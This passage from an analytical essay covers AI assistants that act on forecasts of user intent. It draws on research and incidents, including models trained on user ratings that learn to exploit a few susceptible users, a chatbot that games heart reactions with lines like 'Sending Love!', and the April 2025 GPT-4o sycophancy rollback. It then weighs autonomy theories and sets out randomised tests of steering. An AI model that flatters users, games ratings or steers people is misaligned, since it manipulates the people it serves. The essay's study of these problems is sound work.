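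The result with 2% of users partly addresses the objection, since it requires only a few people to reward bad advice. The same pattern appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, though all the models in the study are weak by current standards. There is much less evidence on slow, long-term steering. Most conversations lasted one or two exchanges, and when the researchers extended them to as many as ten, training became unstable and produced no clear increase in harm.

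Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta later tested a milder version of this incentive on real people in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). They trained a model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a reply with a heart, and used its predictions as part of the reward for a new chatbot. Users gave hearts to about one message in a thousand. In a live trial with at least a million prompts per version, giving the predictions a small weight in the reward raised the rate of heart reactions by 9.7%, and a weight three times as large raised it by 28%.

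The replies became more bubbly, and scores for helpfulness and safety fell. When the researchers optimised more strongly for hearts, the chatbot began to end its messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", because people often use a heart to close a conversation. The chatbot had learned to bring about the behaviour that earned the reward, as we would expect from the simulated experiments. But getting someone to tap a heart is very different from getting them to skip their medication, and the trial didn't measure whether the chatbot changed anyone's decisions.

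### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known real case came in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap. It began restoring the previous version on Monday.

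The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, which each looked beneficial, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It also said that user ratings can favour agreeable replies, which probably amplified the shift. In some cases, the model's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had acknowledged that the update "focused too much on short-term feedback".

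Before OpenAI released the new model, a small group of users tried it and seemed to like it, and the company's standard tests looked good. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive signals from users. The review before launch therefore shared a weakness with the training reward it was supposed to check, since both depended partly on whether people liked the replies.

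The case is weaker evidence about steering than about sycophancy. OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and published no figures on how much the ratings contributed. It also didn't report whether people acted on the impulses the model encouraged.

### What ratings do tell a developer

Developers still have reason to use ratings. In its account, OpenAI calls them "often useful" because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Han and colleagues add that trained annotators, the usual alternative for judging replies, follow guidelines that someone else wrote and may not share users' priorities. For example, an annotator can't easily tell that a particular user finds Friday notifications irritating.

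Han and colleagues also found that if the share of a new user's messages that received a heart was ten percentage points higher on the first day, the odds that they were still using the chatbot in the second week were 8% higher. This is only a correlation, and returning to a chatbot isn't the same as benefiting from it. Across ten new model versions, the heart predictor's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in heart reactions among real users.

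But those ten models had not trained directly on hearts. The predictor was reliable for models that earned hearts in the ordinary way, and the loving goodbyes appeared once a model was trained to score well on the predictor. Ratings can therefore be good evidence about an assistant until they become its main target. Even the simulated experiments fit this view. When 2% of users were susceptible, training taught the model to exploit a few people but also rewarded it for giving good advice to everyone else, because those other users' ratings were sound.

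When an assistant acts on forecasts of intent, its developer probably learns more from a low rating than from a high one. If a user marks the curry suggestion as unhelpful, the rating shows that it was unwelcome. A thumbs-up shows that she liked it, but not that she wanted curry before the assistant suggested it.

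## When steering by forecast violates a user's autonomy

The user had meant to cook the vegetables in the fridge, but at six o'clock she saw the curry order the assistant had prepared, began to want it, and tapped. She enjoyed the meal and would say she was glad she had it, but her thumbs-up may not settle whether the assistant treated her properly. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether anything went wrong, and their disagreement is about *autonomy*, roughly a person's ability to run her life by her own wants and reasons. Since the meal did her no harm, any complaint has to be about how she came to want it.

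### Better off by her own standards

The best-known defence of the assistant comes from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who argue in *Nudge* (2008) that people always meet their options in some arrangement. A cafeteria has to put some dish at eye level, and a phone's home screen has to show something. Since an arrangement is unavoidable, they recommend one that makes people better off "as judged by themselves". The curry seems to meet this standard because the user herself is pleased with it.

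Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, explains where this test works and where it has problems. It works for Luke, a heart patient who sometimes forgets his pills and is glad of his doctor's reminder texts. It also works for Ted, who has long wanted to stop smoking and finally stops because of the graphic pictures on the packets. Both wanted the result before the nudge as well as afterwards.

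Mary is a harder case. Her default health plan is cheap with limited cover, and she prefers it to the alternatives. If her default had been an expensive plan with generous cover, she would have preferred that one. She would be content with either plan.

If the takeaway user's standards changed when she saw the button, the test becomes circular for her too. At five o'clock she judged cooking better, but at seven she judged curry better. If the assistant had suggested soup, she might have preferred soup at seven. If her later judgement counts, any suggestion passes as long as it makes her want the dish, but if only her earlier judgement counts, the assistant could never introduce her to a dish she didn't expect to like.

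Sunstein accepts that the test gives no unique answer in such cases. Someone would have to look directly at Mary's welfare, or at what informed people choose when they have to choose actively. He argues that the test still rules some things out, since the assistant would have failed if Mary had disliked the curry. But an assistant that has learned which suggestions people rate highly will rarely fail in this way.

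In *Better off, as judged by themselves* (2017), the economist Robert Sugden argues that the problem goes deeper, because a judgement that changed once can change again. Thomas, a patient in one of Sunstein's examples, agrees to an operation because his doctor stresses what he could lose without it. Shortly before surgery he might read a website that stresses the risks, and wish he had refused. His judgement depends on how someone presents the options, so it can't determine how the doctor should present them. The takeaway user may likewise be content on Friday night and less so on Sunday, when she throws out the vegetables, so a developer who wants to know whether she is content has to decide when to ask.

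One possible solution is to look for her *latent preferences*, the ones she would reveal if she had full information and made no errors. Sugden argues that psychology gives no good reason to think people have a stable ranking of this kind underneath their inconsistent choices. The philosopher Daniel Hausman makes a similar case in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (2022). This doubt is plausible for choices about dinner. Sunstein describes an office worker, Gretchen, who has no behavioural bias but switches from heavy meals to salads when her employer makes the salads easier to reach, and she enjoys both.

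The claim that some arrangement is unavoidable is also weaker for an assistant than for a cafeteria, which has to put some food at eye level. An assistant can make no suggestion at six o'clock, and the user can still cook or order dinner. Other things will influence her, but none of them will be a button based on a prediction about her.

The verdict changes if she had been trying to cook more and knew that her resolve tends to fail on Fridays. The assistant would then have helped the impulse she wanted to resist, which is the reverse of what the pictures did for Ted. Sunstein and Sugden disagree about how many people see themselves this way. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any self-control issue, large or small, and 70% said they did. Sugden objects that the question began by telling them that many people believe they have such an issue, which is itself a nudge. He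 would rather count how many people take up tools for restraining themselves. At a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, a "panic button" was used to lock about 3,000 accounts a week, or roughly one in 900. So a developer can't safely assume that a user wants protection from her impulses, or that she doesn't.

### Influence that bypasses her judgement

In 2010, Hausman and Welch objected to how nudges work, whatever their results. Collins quotes their comparison in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* between a driver who wears a seat belt only because the law requires it and a person who brushes his teeth because of a subliminal message. The driver has fewer options but still makes up her own mind about them, while the subliminal message takes away the other person's control over his own judgment, even if it benefits him. Hausman and Welch call shaping people's choices for their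 own benefit "alarmingly intrusive" to the extent that it reduces people's control over their own evaluations.

On this view, whether a notification violates the user's autonomy depends on whether it gave her something to consider or bypassed her judgment, even if she is content with the result. If it told her that the restaurant was closing early, she could weigh that. A one-tap order that arrives when she is tired works mainly because it is easy. Many real notifications will do both to some degree.

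One objection is that everyday influences bypass people's judgement all the time. The smell from a restaurant on her way home could have had the same effect, and nobody would say it violated her autonomy. Hausman and Welch partly accept this. If chance influences would have shaped the choice just as strongly, a deliberate nudge arguably leaves the choice no less her own, although they still worry about one person controlling another. They also distinguish influences that distort a decision further from those that don't. A prepared order timed for when she is most tired looks worse by that standard than a reminder that the vegetables won't last until Monday.

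When the influence comes from an assistant, it is less clear who is controlling the user. Perhaps nobody at the company decided that this user should eat curry, or that six o'clock was a good time to catch her. An assistant trained on accepted suggestions can learn to use such moments without anyone planning it. If the lack of a planner excused the influence, developers could avoid responsibility by not looking at what their assistants had learned. It seems more sensible to judge the influence by what the developer rewarded.

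Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum made a narrower complaint in *Online Manipulation* (2019), which defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making. The user can see the notification, but she probably doesn't know why it came at six. If the assistant has learned that she rarely refuses when she is tired, the timing is a hidden influence that exploits a weakness, even though everything in the notification is true. Asking her at noon whether she wanted her usual Friday order would be hard to call manipulation.

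Michael Klenk disputes that manipulation has to be hidden, since people can manipulate each other openly by nagging or by making someone feel guilty. *(Online) Manipulation* (2022) argues that manipulators are always *careless*, in that they choose a method because it works, without concern for whether it helps the other person see her reasons. An assistant has no concerns in the sense that a nagging friend does, but its developer chose what to score. If the developer scores only acceptance, training won't favour a message that informs the user over one that wears her down. A label such as "sent now because you often accept at this hour" would weaken the charge that the influence is hidden, but it wouldn't address the carelessness Klenk describes. The drawback of this account is that it is very broad and probably counts most advertising as manipulation.

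### Whether the want became her own

Another way to judge whether steering violates a user's autonomy is to look at her attitude to her own desire. *The Intercepted Self* (Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, 2025) discusses Harry Frankfurt's idea that people act freely when they endorse the desires they act on. Frankfurt compares two addicts who take a drug from the same compulsion, one who would like to be rid of the craving and one who is happy to have it. In his view, only the willing addict has made the desire his own.

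A user who orders food while still thinking that cooking is the better plan resembles the unwilling addict, on a much smaller scale. The contented user resembles the willing addict, so by Frankfurt's standard the want is hers. This standard has a lot in its favor, because most of her tastes came from other people, and her first curry may well have been a friend's idea. Very few of her wants would count as her own if they had to begin inside her.

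But an assistant might also influence what she endorses. After six months of suggestions, she may have come to think of herself as someone who doesn't really cook, and she will then endorse the Friday curry wholeheartedly. John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) addresses this kind of problem by making autonomy depend on how a desire developed. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if she didn't resist the process that formed it when she attended to that process, or wouldn't have resisted if she had. She must also have an unimpaired ability to reflect on the process without self-deception.

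Suppose someone shows the user that the assistant tried several hours and settled on six because she refuses least often then. She may not mind, like the writer who watched an essay drift in a replay and was comfortable with it, and then the want is hers by both standards. But she may also be annoyed and still like having curry on Fridays. The want then meets Frankfurt's standard because she endorses it, but fails Christman's because she rejects the way she acquired it.

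Christman's standard seems closer to what people dislike about being steered, but it is hard to apply. Users seldom notice how their wants develop, so applying it usually depends on what a user would have thought if she had noticed. That depends on how someone describes the process to her. "It remembered what you like" and "it waited until you were tired" could both be true of the same notification, and she might accept one and resent the other.

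### When there was no intent to violate

The main objection to these complaints is that people often construct their preferences on the spot. Amos Tversky and Thaler wrote in 1990, in a passage that Sunstein quotes, that people's values or preferences are "commonly constructed in the process of elicitation". A user who hadn't thought about dinner had no plan for the assistant to override. An advert, a flatmate or the food at the front of the fridge would otherwise have shaped her choice, and the assistant did so with better knowledge of her tastes.

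This is probably right about many evenings, but a user can have an incomplete intent. She may have no particular dish in mind and still have a budget, a wish to eat before eight and a general aim to cook more. An assistant can respect or ignore those, even if nothing she wanted beforehand determines whether she should have curry or soup.

The objection also weakens the defence it is meant to support. If what she wanted at five o'clock was too flimsy to violate, her satisfaction at seven is flimsy evidence that the assistant did well, because she formed it with the button in front of her. Costella makes a related point about the general argument for nudges. The view that people construct their preferences supports only one of the categories of preference that Sunstein relies on, the one in which the nudge creates the preference. A developer therefore can't claim both that the assistant helps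 users get what they really want and that there was nothing they really wanted. If her preferences were going to be constructed either way, it matters more who influences them and for what purpose.

Schiller and colleagues accept that people don't have fixed preferences. They start from a *relational self*, which develops through a person's dealings with other people, places and tools. They worry that an assistant that anticipates a person's initiatives also intercepts them. The user receives a finished step when she would have taken a first one, so even if she had no intent yet, she may lose the chance to form one.

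They describe two possible outcomes. An assistant that performs best when its user is predictable could keep feeding her existing preferences back to her, until she finds it hard to realise that she wants something different. They call this the "essentialist self 2.0". An assistant built to keep her engaged could instead exploit her changing preferences by continually finding new ones to stimulate. They also suggest that as assistants remove uncertainty from people's lives, people may see fewer open possibilities.

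In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), Iason Gabriel and colleagues suggest, as a safeguard, that an assistant should avoid actions that would surprise its user. This would prevent some wild guesses, but it would also keep the assistant repeating the user's past choices, such as ordering curry. They would let the assistant propose something new if it asked permission first.

The argument about interception is philosophical and comes with no data. People who live together also anticipate each other constantly, so the argument needs an account of what is different about assistants. Someone who makes their partner a cup of tea before she asks has intercepted an initiative too. Schiller and colleagues discuss the case of a human personal assistant, and answer that the human has a position of their own, while an AI assistant exists only in relation to the user's position. They don't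 fully explain why that makes interception worse. One possible reason is that a user can more easily recognise and resist someone else's point of view than a suggestion that seems to come from her own.

### Commitment to goals set with a chatbot

*Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (Schimpf, Christoforakos et al., 2026) reports an experiment that gives some evidence on whether help in forming an intent can weaken it. In the study, 543 people in the UK each used one of five chatbots to choose a personal goal, such as running a marathon, and plan how to act on it. The simplest chatbot displayed two fixed messages and recorded the answers, much like a form. The second added scripted, step-by-step guidance. The other three added suggestions from GPT-4o, feedback from GPT-4o on vague answers, or both. The study took place in December 2024, so its model is old by current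 standards.

| Chatbot | Goal specificity (0–4) | Commitment (1–5) | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form only | 2.15 | 4.22 | 5.87 |
| Guidance | 2.74 | 4.06 | 5.56 |
| Guidance and suggestions | 2.63 | 3.93 | 5.52 |
| Guidance and feedback | 3.41 | 3.96 | 5.36 |
| All three | 3.62 | 3.96 | 5.22 |

People who used the most elaborate chatbot wrote much more specific goals than people who used the form, but they felt less committed to them and had a weaker intention to act. The difference in commitment is listed as 0.10 and not significant in the paper's main text, but as 0.24 with a p-value of 0.005 in the appendix. The appendix is probably right, because the two groups' averages differ by 0.26.

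Schimpf and colleagues suggest that the elaborate chatbots may have reduced people's sense of autonomy. Their other, less worrying explanation is that people who spell out a goal see how much effort it will take and judge it more realistically. The study didn't measure either. The group with suggestions had the lowest commitment, but its goals were no more specific than those of the group with guidance alone. This counts slightly against the second explanation, though the gap in commitment between those two groups could be due to chance.

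The participants also named their own goals, so the chatbots weren't forecasting what anyone wanted. Nobody followed up to see who reached their goal. The most useful detail for developers of assistants may be that people's attitudes to the chatbot didn't differ detectably between the groups, so ratings alone would have missed that the help left some people less committed to their own plans.

### True forecasts and who answers for them

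Something may be wrong with how the developer arrived at a correct forecast even if the user has no complaint. In *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, King and Mertens (2023) ask what is wrong with self-fulfilling forecasts apart from any bad outcomes. They call a forecast *transformative* if the outcome wouldn't have happened without it. The curry forecast is transformative if she would otherwise have cooked. A forecast is *operative* if it brought about an outcome that would have happened anyway, as when a user who had already decided on curry taps the prepared order instead of ringing the restaurant. Their definition of a self-fulfilling forecast covers both kinds, so such a forecast needn't interfere with what anyone wanted.

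King and Mertens fault such forecasts for hiding mistakes. They imagine two police captains who receive daily forecasts of where crime will be high, without knowing that a software bug has made the forecasts random. One captain sends extra officers to the predicted places. The officers record more crime there, so the forecasts look accurate. The other captain rotates officers through those places without changing how many patrol them, finds no match between forecasts and crime, and so has a reason to ask the data scientists what is wrong.

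An assistant that prepares whatever it forecasts is in the first captain's position if its model of the user is faulty. The fault is harder to find when the user is content, because a complaint might have been the only other sign of it. The developer may then trust the forecasts more because they keep coming true, which King and Mertens call a *credibility feedback loop*. In medicine, *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can remain accurate after doctors start using it even though its use harms patients.

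It can also be hard to hold anyone responsible for the outcome. King and Mertens trace this to what they call a *process mistake*, in which people treat something as independent of their work when their work actually influences it. Suppose someone asks why a user now eats curry every Friday. The team that built the forecaster can say that the forecaster only predicts, while the team that built the prepared order can say they were responding to what the user was going to want. Both may be sincere, since neither set out to change her diet. Companies make this worse when they separate the people who build a model from the people who use its output, as some business advice recommends.

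Recognising the loop helps, but it doesn't remove the hidden errors. In one of King and Mertens's examples, doctors predict that a patient in a coma will have a poor outcome and decide to withdraw life support. Everyone involved knows that the decision will make the prediction come true and can explain why it was made, but nobody can learn whether the prognosis was wrong. A user who knowingly agrees to a standing Friday order is in a less serious version of the same position. She has authorised the meals, but they are no longer evidence of what she would have chosen.

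*We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* (Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen, 2025) argues that systems whose predictions shape outcomes place new responsibilities on developers, deployers, regulators and policy-makers. An earlier paper, *Making a Murderer* (Khosrowi and van Basshuysen, 2024), argues that tools for predicting whether defendants will reoffend may cause some of the crime they predict. It adds that these effects can severely harm individuals and society, so the people who develop and use the tools have responsibilities too. A developer whose assistant is built to act on its forecasts can expect those forecasts to influence users, so the developer would seem to have similar responsibilities.

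A developer might also make forecasts self-fulfilling on purpose, believing that the outcome is good for people. *Performative Paternalism*, a 2025 preprint, objects that scientists who do this with their models would impose their own values on others while appearing only to follow the science. The same objection would apply to a company that steers its users towards healthier dinners and describes the result as knowing them well. King and Mertens add that such a scheme works only while somebody is unaware of it. A user who knows that the assistant "predicts" salad to get her to eat it can treat the prediction as a proposal and turn it down.

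### Markets in predicted intent

The contented user's case looks different if a restaurant paid for the suggestion. Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn warn in *Beware the Intention Economy* (2024) of a market in which companies collect, forecast and sell signals of what people intend to do. Advertisers already pay for attention, but in an *intention economy* they would pay for access to a plan while the person is still forming it. A language model could draw the plan out in conversation and steer it towards the highest bidder. For example, if a user had mentioned feeling overworked, an assistant might offer to book tickets for a film she had talked about.

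Chaudhary and Penn base this warning largely on what technology companies have said and published, so it describes where the industry could go and doesn't measure how far it has gone. But payment would affect several of the arguments above. The user may enjoy the curry just as much if the restaurant outbid its rivals to become her "usual", so a test based on her satisfaction might not detect the bid's influence. The case against the assistant gets stronger by Klenk's standard, because the bid gives it a reason to suggest the curry that has nothing to do with her. If learning about the bid would make her reject the way her Friday habit developed, the habit fails Christman's test. Payment also means that someone intended the outcome and can be held to account, although the user may have no way of finding out who.

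### The facts each account needs

A log of accepted suggestions contains very little of the information needed to apply these accounts to a real user.

| Account | Was the contented user wronged? | Facts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sunstein and Thaler | No, but the test is circular if her standards moved | What she wanted beforehand, what she thinks at several later times, and whether another suggestion would have pleased her as much |
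| Hausman and Welch | Yes, if the suggestion got round her judgement | Whether it worked by informing her or by its timing and ease |
| Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum | Yes, if the influence was hidden and exploited a weakness | What she knew about why it came when it did, and whether the assistant had learned to use her tiredness |
| Klenk | Yes, if the assistant selected it only because it works | What the developer rewarded in training, and who paid |
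| Frankfurt | No | Whether she is glad to have the want |
| Christman | Only if she would have resisted the process | How the want developed, and what she would think of that on clear reflection |
| King and Mertens | Not necessarily, but the forecast may hide an error | Whether she would have ordered anyway, and whether the developer treated her order as independent evidence |

Some of these facts concern how the evening would have gone otherwise, and the user may not know what she would have done. Klenk's account requires the least information from her, because the developer already knows what the assistant was trained to achieve.

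## How to test whether a forecast caused the intent it predicted

Nobody can observe what the user would have done on a particular Friday without the assistant. But a developer can estimate the assistant's effect by comparing Fridays, or users, that are alike except that the assistant acted on its forecast in some cases and not in others. Developers can't get this comparison from the scores they routinely collect.

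### Why the usual scores can't answer the question

A forecaster can stay accurate because it changes people. In an example from van Amsterdam and colleagues, a hospital predicts which cancer patients will survive for six months and reserves palliative radiotherapy for those with the best prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond to it better. Their survival gets worse, which widens the gap between the two groups, so the model separates survivors from non-survivors at least as well as before. In other cases, accuracy rises in the same way but patients do better, so accuracy doesn't show what effect the forecasts had.

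Calibration is slightly more informative, but only for a developer who has data from before the assistant existed. The forecasts of 40% and 70% for the takeaway user were both calibrated, but van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, for the medical decisions they study, that if one fixed model is calibrated both before and after deployment, using it made no difference to outcomes. If a developer froze a forecaster at launch and it then lost calibration, that would be weak evidence that the forecasts had influenced the user, though the user's behaviour might have changed for another reason, such as a new job. Retraining removes this evidence because it refits the forecasts to the new behaviour.

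Acceptance alone doesn't show whether the assistant detected a want or created it, so counting every accepted suggestion as one or the other can mislead. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015) studied clicks on Amazon's "Customers who bought this also bought" lists in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*. For the products they analysed, at least 75% of that activity would probably have occurred without the recommendations. For example, someone who clicks on a recommended hat while buying winter gloves might well have searched for a hat anyway.

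User satisfaction is no better as a test, because a developer can't treat a high rating as a sign that no steering took place. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed ratings of conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. Conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This doesn't prove that people prefer being steered, since the researchers couldn't see how the same users would have rated a different reply.

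### Asking what she wants before the forecast appears

The most direct evidence of an earlier intent is a record of it. At five o'clock, before showing anything, the assistant could ask the user what she plans for dinner, and the developer could compare her answer with what she did. The comparison can separate situations that look identical in an ordinary log, since a user who has settled on curry, one who means to cook and one with no plan will probably answer differently.

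However, a change of plan doesn't prove that the assistant caused it. Suppose she says on 65 of 100 Fridays that she will cook, then orders a takeaway on 36 of those 65 after seeing the prepared order. If she would have ordered one on 8 of those 65 Fridays anyway, the assistant accounts for a net increase of 28. To find the 8, the developer needs Fridays on which she states her plan but then sees no prepared order. Recording her intent therefore works best alongside a randomised test.

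Asking the question can also change the user's intent, both through the question-behaviour effect and because a user with no plan may invent one to answer. The developer can check for this by asking on a random half of Fridays and comparing how often the user orders takeaway on Fridays with and without the question. "Any plans for dinner?" probably influences her less than a question that mentions takeaway, but the answers are harder to score, because "something easy" could mean ordering curry or making toast.

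### Withheld trials

A *withheld trial* is a randomly chosen occasion on which the assistant makes a forecast but neither shows it nor acts on it. The developer compares what the user does on these occasions with what she does when the assistant acts on its forecast. The developer has to make the random choice after the forecast, and only on occasions when the assistant would otherwise have acted. If the forecast is that she will order food on a Friday, the withheld Fridays and the others should then differ only by chance in things like how tired she is or what is in the fridge. Any difference in her order rate beyond chance is the effect of the assistant's acting.

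Withholding the prepared order on some Fridays helps distinguish a self-fulfilling forecast from one that is merely correct. If the assistant forecasts a 70% chance that a user will order, and she also orders on 70% of the Fridays when it withholds the prepared order, it has predicted what she would do anyway. If she orders on 70% of Fridays with the prepared order and 40% without it, preparing the order raised her ordering rate by 30 percentage points.

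Even then, the developer doesn't know which orders the assistant caused. If the prepared order never discourages her from ordering a takeaway, it caused 30 of every 70 orders, or 43%. If it sometimes does, it must have caused more than 30 to produce the same overall difference, and the share could be as high as 86%. Order rates alone can't narrow that range. They also can't show whether she came to want the curry or ordered it while still thinking cooking was the better plan, which is another reason to record her intent.

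Chance limits what the comparison can detect. With two equal arms and true order rates of $p_1$ and $p_2$, the usual formula for the number of occasions needed in each arm is

$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% when there is no effect, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the stated size.

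| Order rates to tell apart | Occasions in each arm | Time needed for one user, at one Friday a week |
|---|---|---|
| 40% and 70% | 40 | 18 months |
| 60% and 70% | 350 | 14 years |
| 40% and 50% | 385 | 15 years |
| 40% and 45% | 1,530 | 59 years |

With a single user and a weekly choice, a developer can find only large effects. Withholding less often makes the test longer, so if the assistant holds back on one Friday in ten, finding the 30-point effect takes about 230 Fridays instead of 80. More frequent choices are easier to study, since an assistant that drafts several emails a day could reach 80 occasions within a few weeks. The formula also assumes that occasions are independent, which isn't quite true when one choice affects the next, as when someone eats Friday's leftovers on Saturday.

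Pooling data from ten thousand users could provide more than 3,060 occasions in one evening, enough to detect a five-point effect. But the result is an average, which can hide opposite effects on different users.

Withheld trials can also fail in more ordinary ways. If the user rings the restaurant on a Friday when the notification is withheld, and the assistant never learns of it, the developer will underestimate how often she orders unprompted and overestimate the notification's effect. If she has come to expect the notification, its absence may prompt her to look for it. And if the assistant normally places the order itself, skipping the order without warning could leave her with no dinner, so the developer should at least get her agreement beforehand.

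### Lessons from mobile health

Health researchers already run experiments like this. *Sample Size Calculations for Micro-randomized Trials in mHealth* (Liao, Klasnja and colleagues, 2015) describes the *micro-randomised trial*, in which an app may randomise each participant on hundreds or thousands of occasions when it could offer help.

*The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) explains the method using HeartSteps, an app that encourages inactive people to move more. In its trial, 37 people used the app for six weeks. Five times a day, at times each person had chosen in advance, the app randomly decided whether to suggest some activity, with a 0.6 probability of doing so. The researchers then counted the person's steps over the next 30 minutes. The app never sent a suggestion when its sensors indicated that the person might be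 driving or was already walking.

Across up to 210 decision points per person, a suggestion raised the step count by about 14% on average. The plausible range ran from slightly below zero to 31%, so some doubt remained even after thousands of randomised occasions. The effect also fell steeply, from an estimated 66% on the first day to 16% about halfway through. A developer who tested an assistant's notifications for only a week might therefore overestimate their lasting effect.

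The 30-minute window was a compromise between a shorter one, which might not have given people time to act, and a longer one, which would have made a two-minute walk hard to detect among all their other steps. Qian and colleagues also warn that someone who walks after a suggestion may walk less later. In the takeaway case, a prepared order on Friday might only bring forward an order she would have placed on Saturday, and a developer who counted only Fridays would wrongly conclude that the prepared order had created a new intent.

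A more serious difficulty comes from what happened before the trial. Micro-randomised trials estimate a *causal excursion effect*, the effect of departing from the usual schedule on one occasion. Leaving aside the condition that a suggestion must be appropriate at the time, it is

$$\text{effect} = \mathbb{E}\big[S(h, \text{sent})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[S(h, \text{not sent})\big].$$

Here $S$ is what the person does next (in HeartSteps, the number of steps), $h$ is the series of earlier decisions to send or not, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over people and their histories. Both terms use the same $h$, so the comparison leaves out any effect the earlier suggestions had on the person's habits, and the measured effect depends on the schedule. Qian and colleagues point out that one more suggestion may do much less for someone who gets four a day than for someone who gets one every other day.

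Suppose that after the assistant has prepared curry orders for a year, the user's rate of ordering curry without a prompt has risen from 40% to 60%. If the rate with a prompt is 70%, withheld trials now find an effect of 10 points, although the full shift from the original 40% is 30 points. Detecting a 10-point effect takes about 350 occasions in each arm, compared with 40 for a 30-point effect. The assistant's influence therefore looks smallest, and is hardest to detect, among the users whose habits it has changed most.

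### Showing a plausible alternative at random

On some Fridays, chosen at random, the assistant could put a Thai meal on the user's order button instead of the curry it forecast. If she orders the curry on 70% of curry Fridays and the Thai meal on 68% of Thai Fridays, the forecast reflected very little of her taste, and she mostly ordered whatever was on the button. If she orders the Thai meal on only 15% of Thai Fridays, the forecast reflected a real preference.

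A test that always prompts her with one meal or the other can isolate her choice of dish, but it can't show whether she would have ordered a takeaway at all. Withheld trials can show that, though they don't isolate the choice of dish in the same way. The test that always prompts her also needs a fair alternative, because offering a restaurant she dislikes would make any forecast of curry look accurate. Some users will object to an assistant that deliberately offers what it considers second best, even occasionally.

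Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, ran a test of this kind on search engines without needing the companies' cooperation. They recruited 85 people to install a browser extension called Powermeter. When a participant searched on Google or Bing, the extension hid the page for about 40 milliseconds, then showed the results in a randomly chosen arrangement, such as one with the first two results swapped. It recorded the position of each result they clicked but not their search terms. Over four months it collected 56,971 clicks, of which 45,625 remained after the researchers removed unusable ones. Nearly all were on Google.

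Google's top result got 43% of clicks in its normal place, but 24% when the extension moved it down by one, and it lost more than half its clicks when moved down by two. In each reordered version, whichever result came first still got the most clicks, so a developer who saw the clicks from only one of these rankings might have concluded that it was right. But Google's usual first result also got more clicks in the top position than other results did there. The ranking therefore reflected relevance to some extent, but also steered people towards whatever was on top.

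The researchers had contacted the volunteers personally, so the exact figures may not hold for everyone. They discarded each person's first four days of clicks, in case knowing about the experiment changed how people searched, and kept the rearrangements small enough that people were unlikely to notice. Larger rearrangements might have had larger effects.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues wanted to estimate *performative power*, a measure of how far a company can move its users. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define it in two steps:

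$$D(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\big[d(z_i, z_i^{a})\big], \qquad P = \sup_{a} D(a).$$

For each of the $N$ users, $z_i$ is the data that user $i$ produces now, and $z_i^a$ is the data she would produce if the company took action $a$. The function $d$ measures the distance between the two. $D(a)$ is the average change that action $a$ would cause across all users, and performative power $P$ is the largest value of $D(a)$ among the actions open to the company. Nobody can try every action, but the measured effect of any one action gives a lower bound on $P$.

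For users like the one who goes from 40% to 70%, an assistant that currently does nothing has a performative power of at least 0.30, and placing orders without asking might push it higher. Opposite effects don't cancel, because the formula averages distances, so performative power is at least 0.20 in the earlier example where a prepared order moved half of users up by 20 points and the rest down by 20. The measure doesn't distinguish changes that users welcome from ones they don't.

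In Hardt and colleagues' theoretical model, personalisation increases performative power and competition reduces it. Assistants personalise heavily, and a user may not want to switch to a rival that has no information about her, so assistants could have considerable performative power.

### Control groups that last for months

To measure how forecasts affect habits, a developer can randomly assign some new users to a version of the assistant that never acts on its forecasts, and compare them with users of the full version after six months or a year. In the takeaway case, this would show the whole 30-point shift, because the control group never had the chance to form the habit. The control users have to be new because experienced users would keep their habits for a while.

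Qian and colleagues describe a trial that combined both kinds of randomisation. BariFit, a programme for people who had had weight-loss surgery, randomly assigned each participant to one of two methods of setting daily step goals for all 120 days. It also randomised activity suggestions and reminders to record food throughout the trial. The same combination could also measure an assistant's effect through habit. If comparing users with the control group gives a total effect of 30 points, and withholding individual forecasts gives an immediate effect of 10, the other 20 presumably come from habit.

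This comparison needs many users because their tastes already differ. Suppose their unaided order rates have a standard deviation of 20 points and the developer follows each person for 26 Fridays. Finding a five-point difference would then take about 310 users in each group. A large company could easily include that many, but the comparison wouldn't show how the forecasts affected any particular user.

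Dropouts are a bigger threat, because users with the quieter assistant may stop using it or install a rival that sends suggestions. If those who leave are the ones who most wanted help with dinner, the remaining control group will be keener cooks than average, and the full version will seem to have caused more takeaway orders than it did.

### Asking again later

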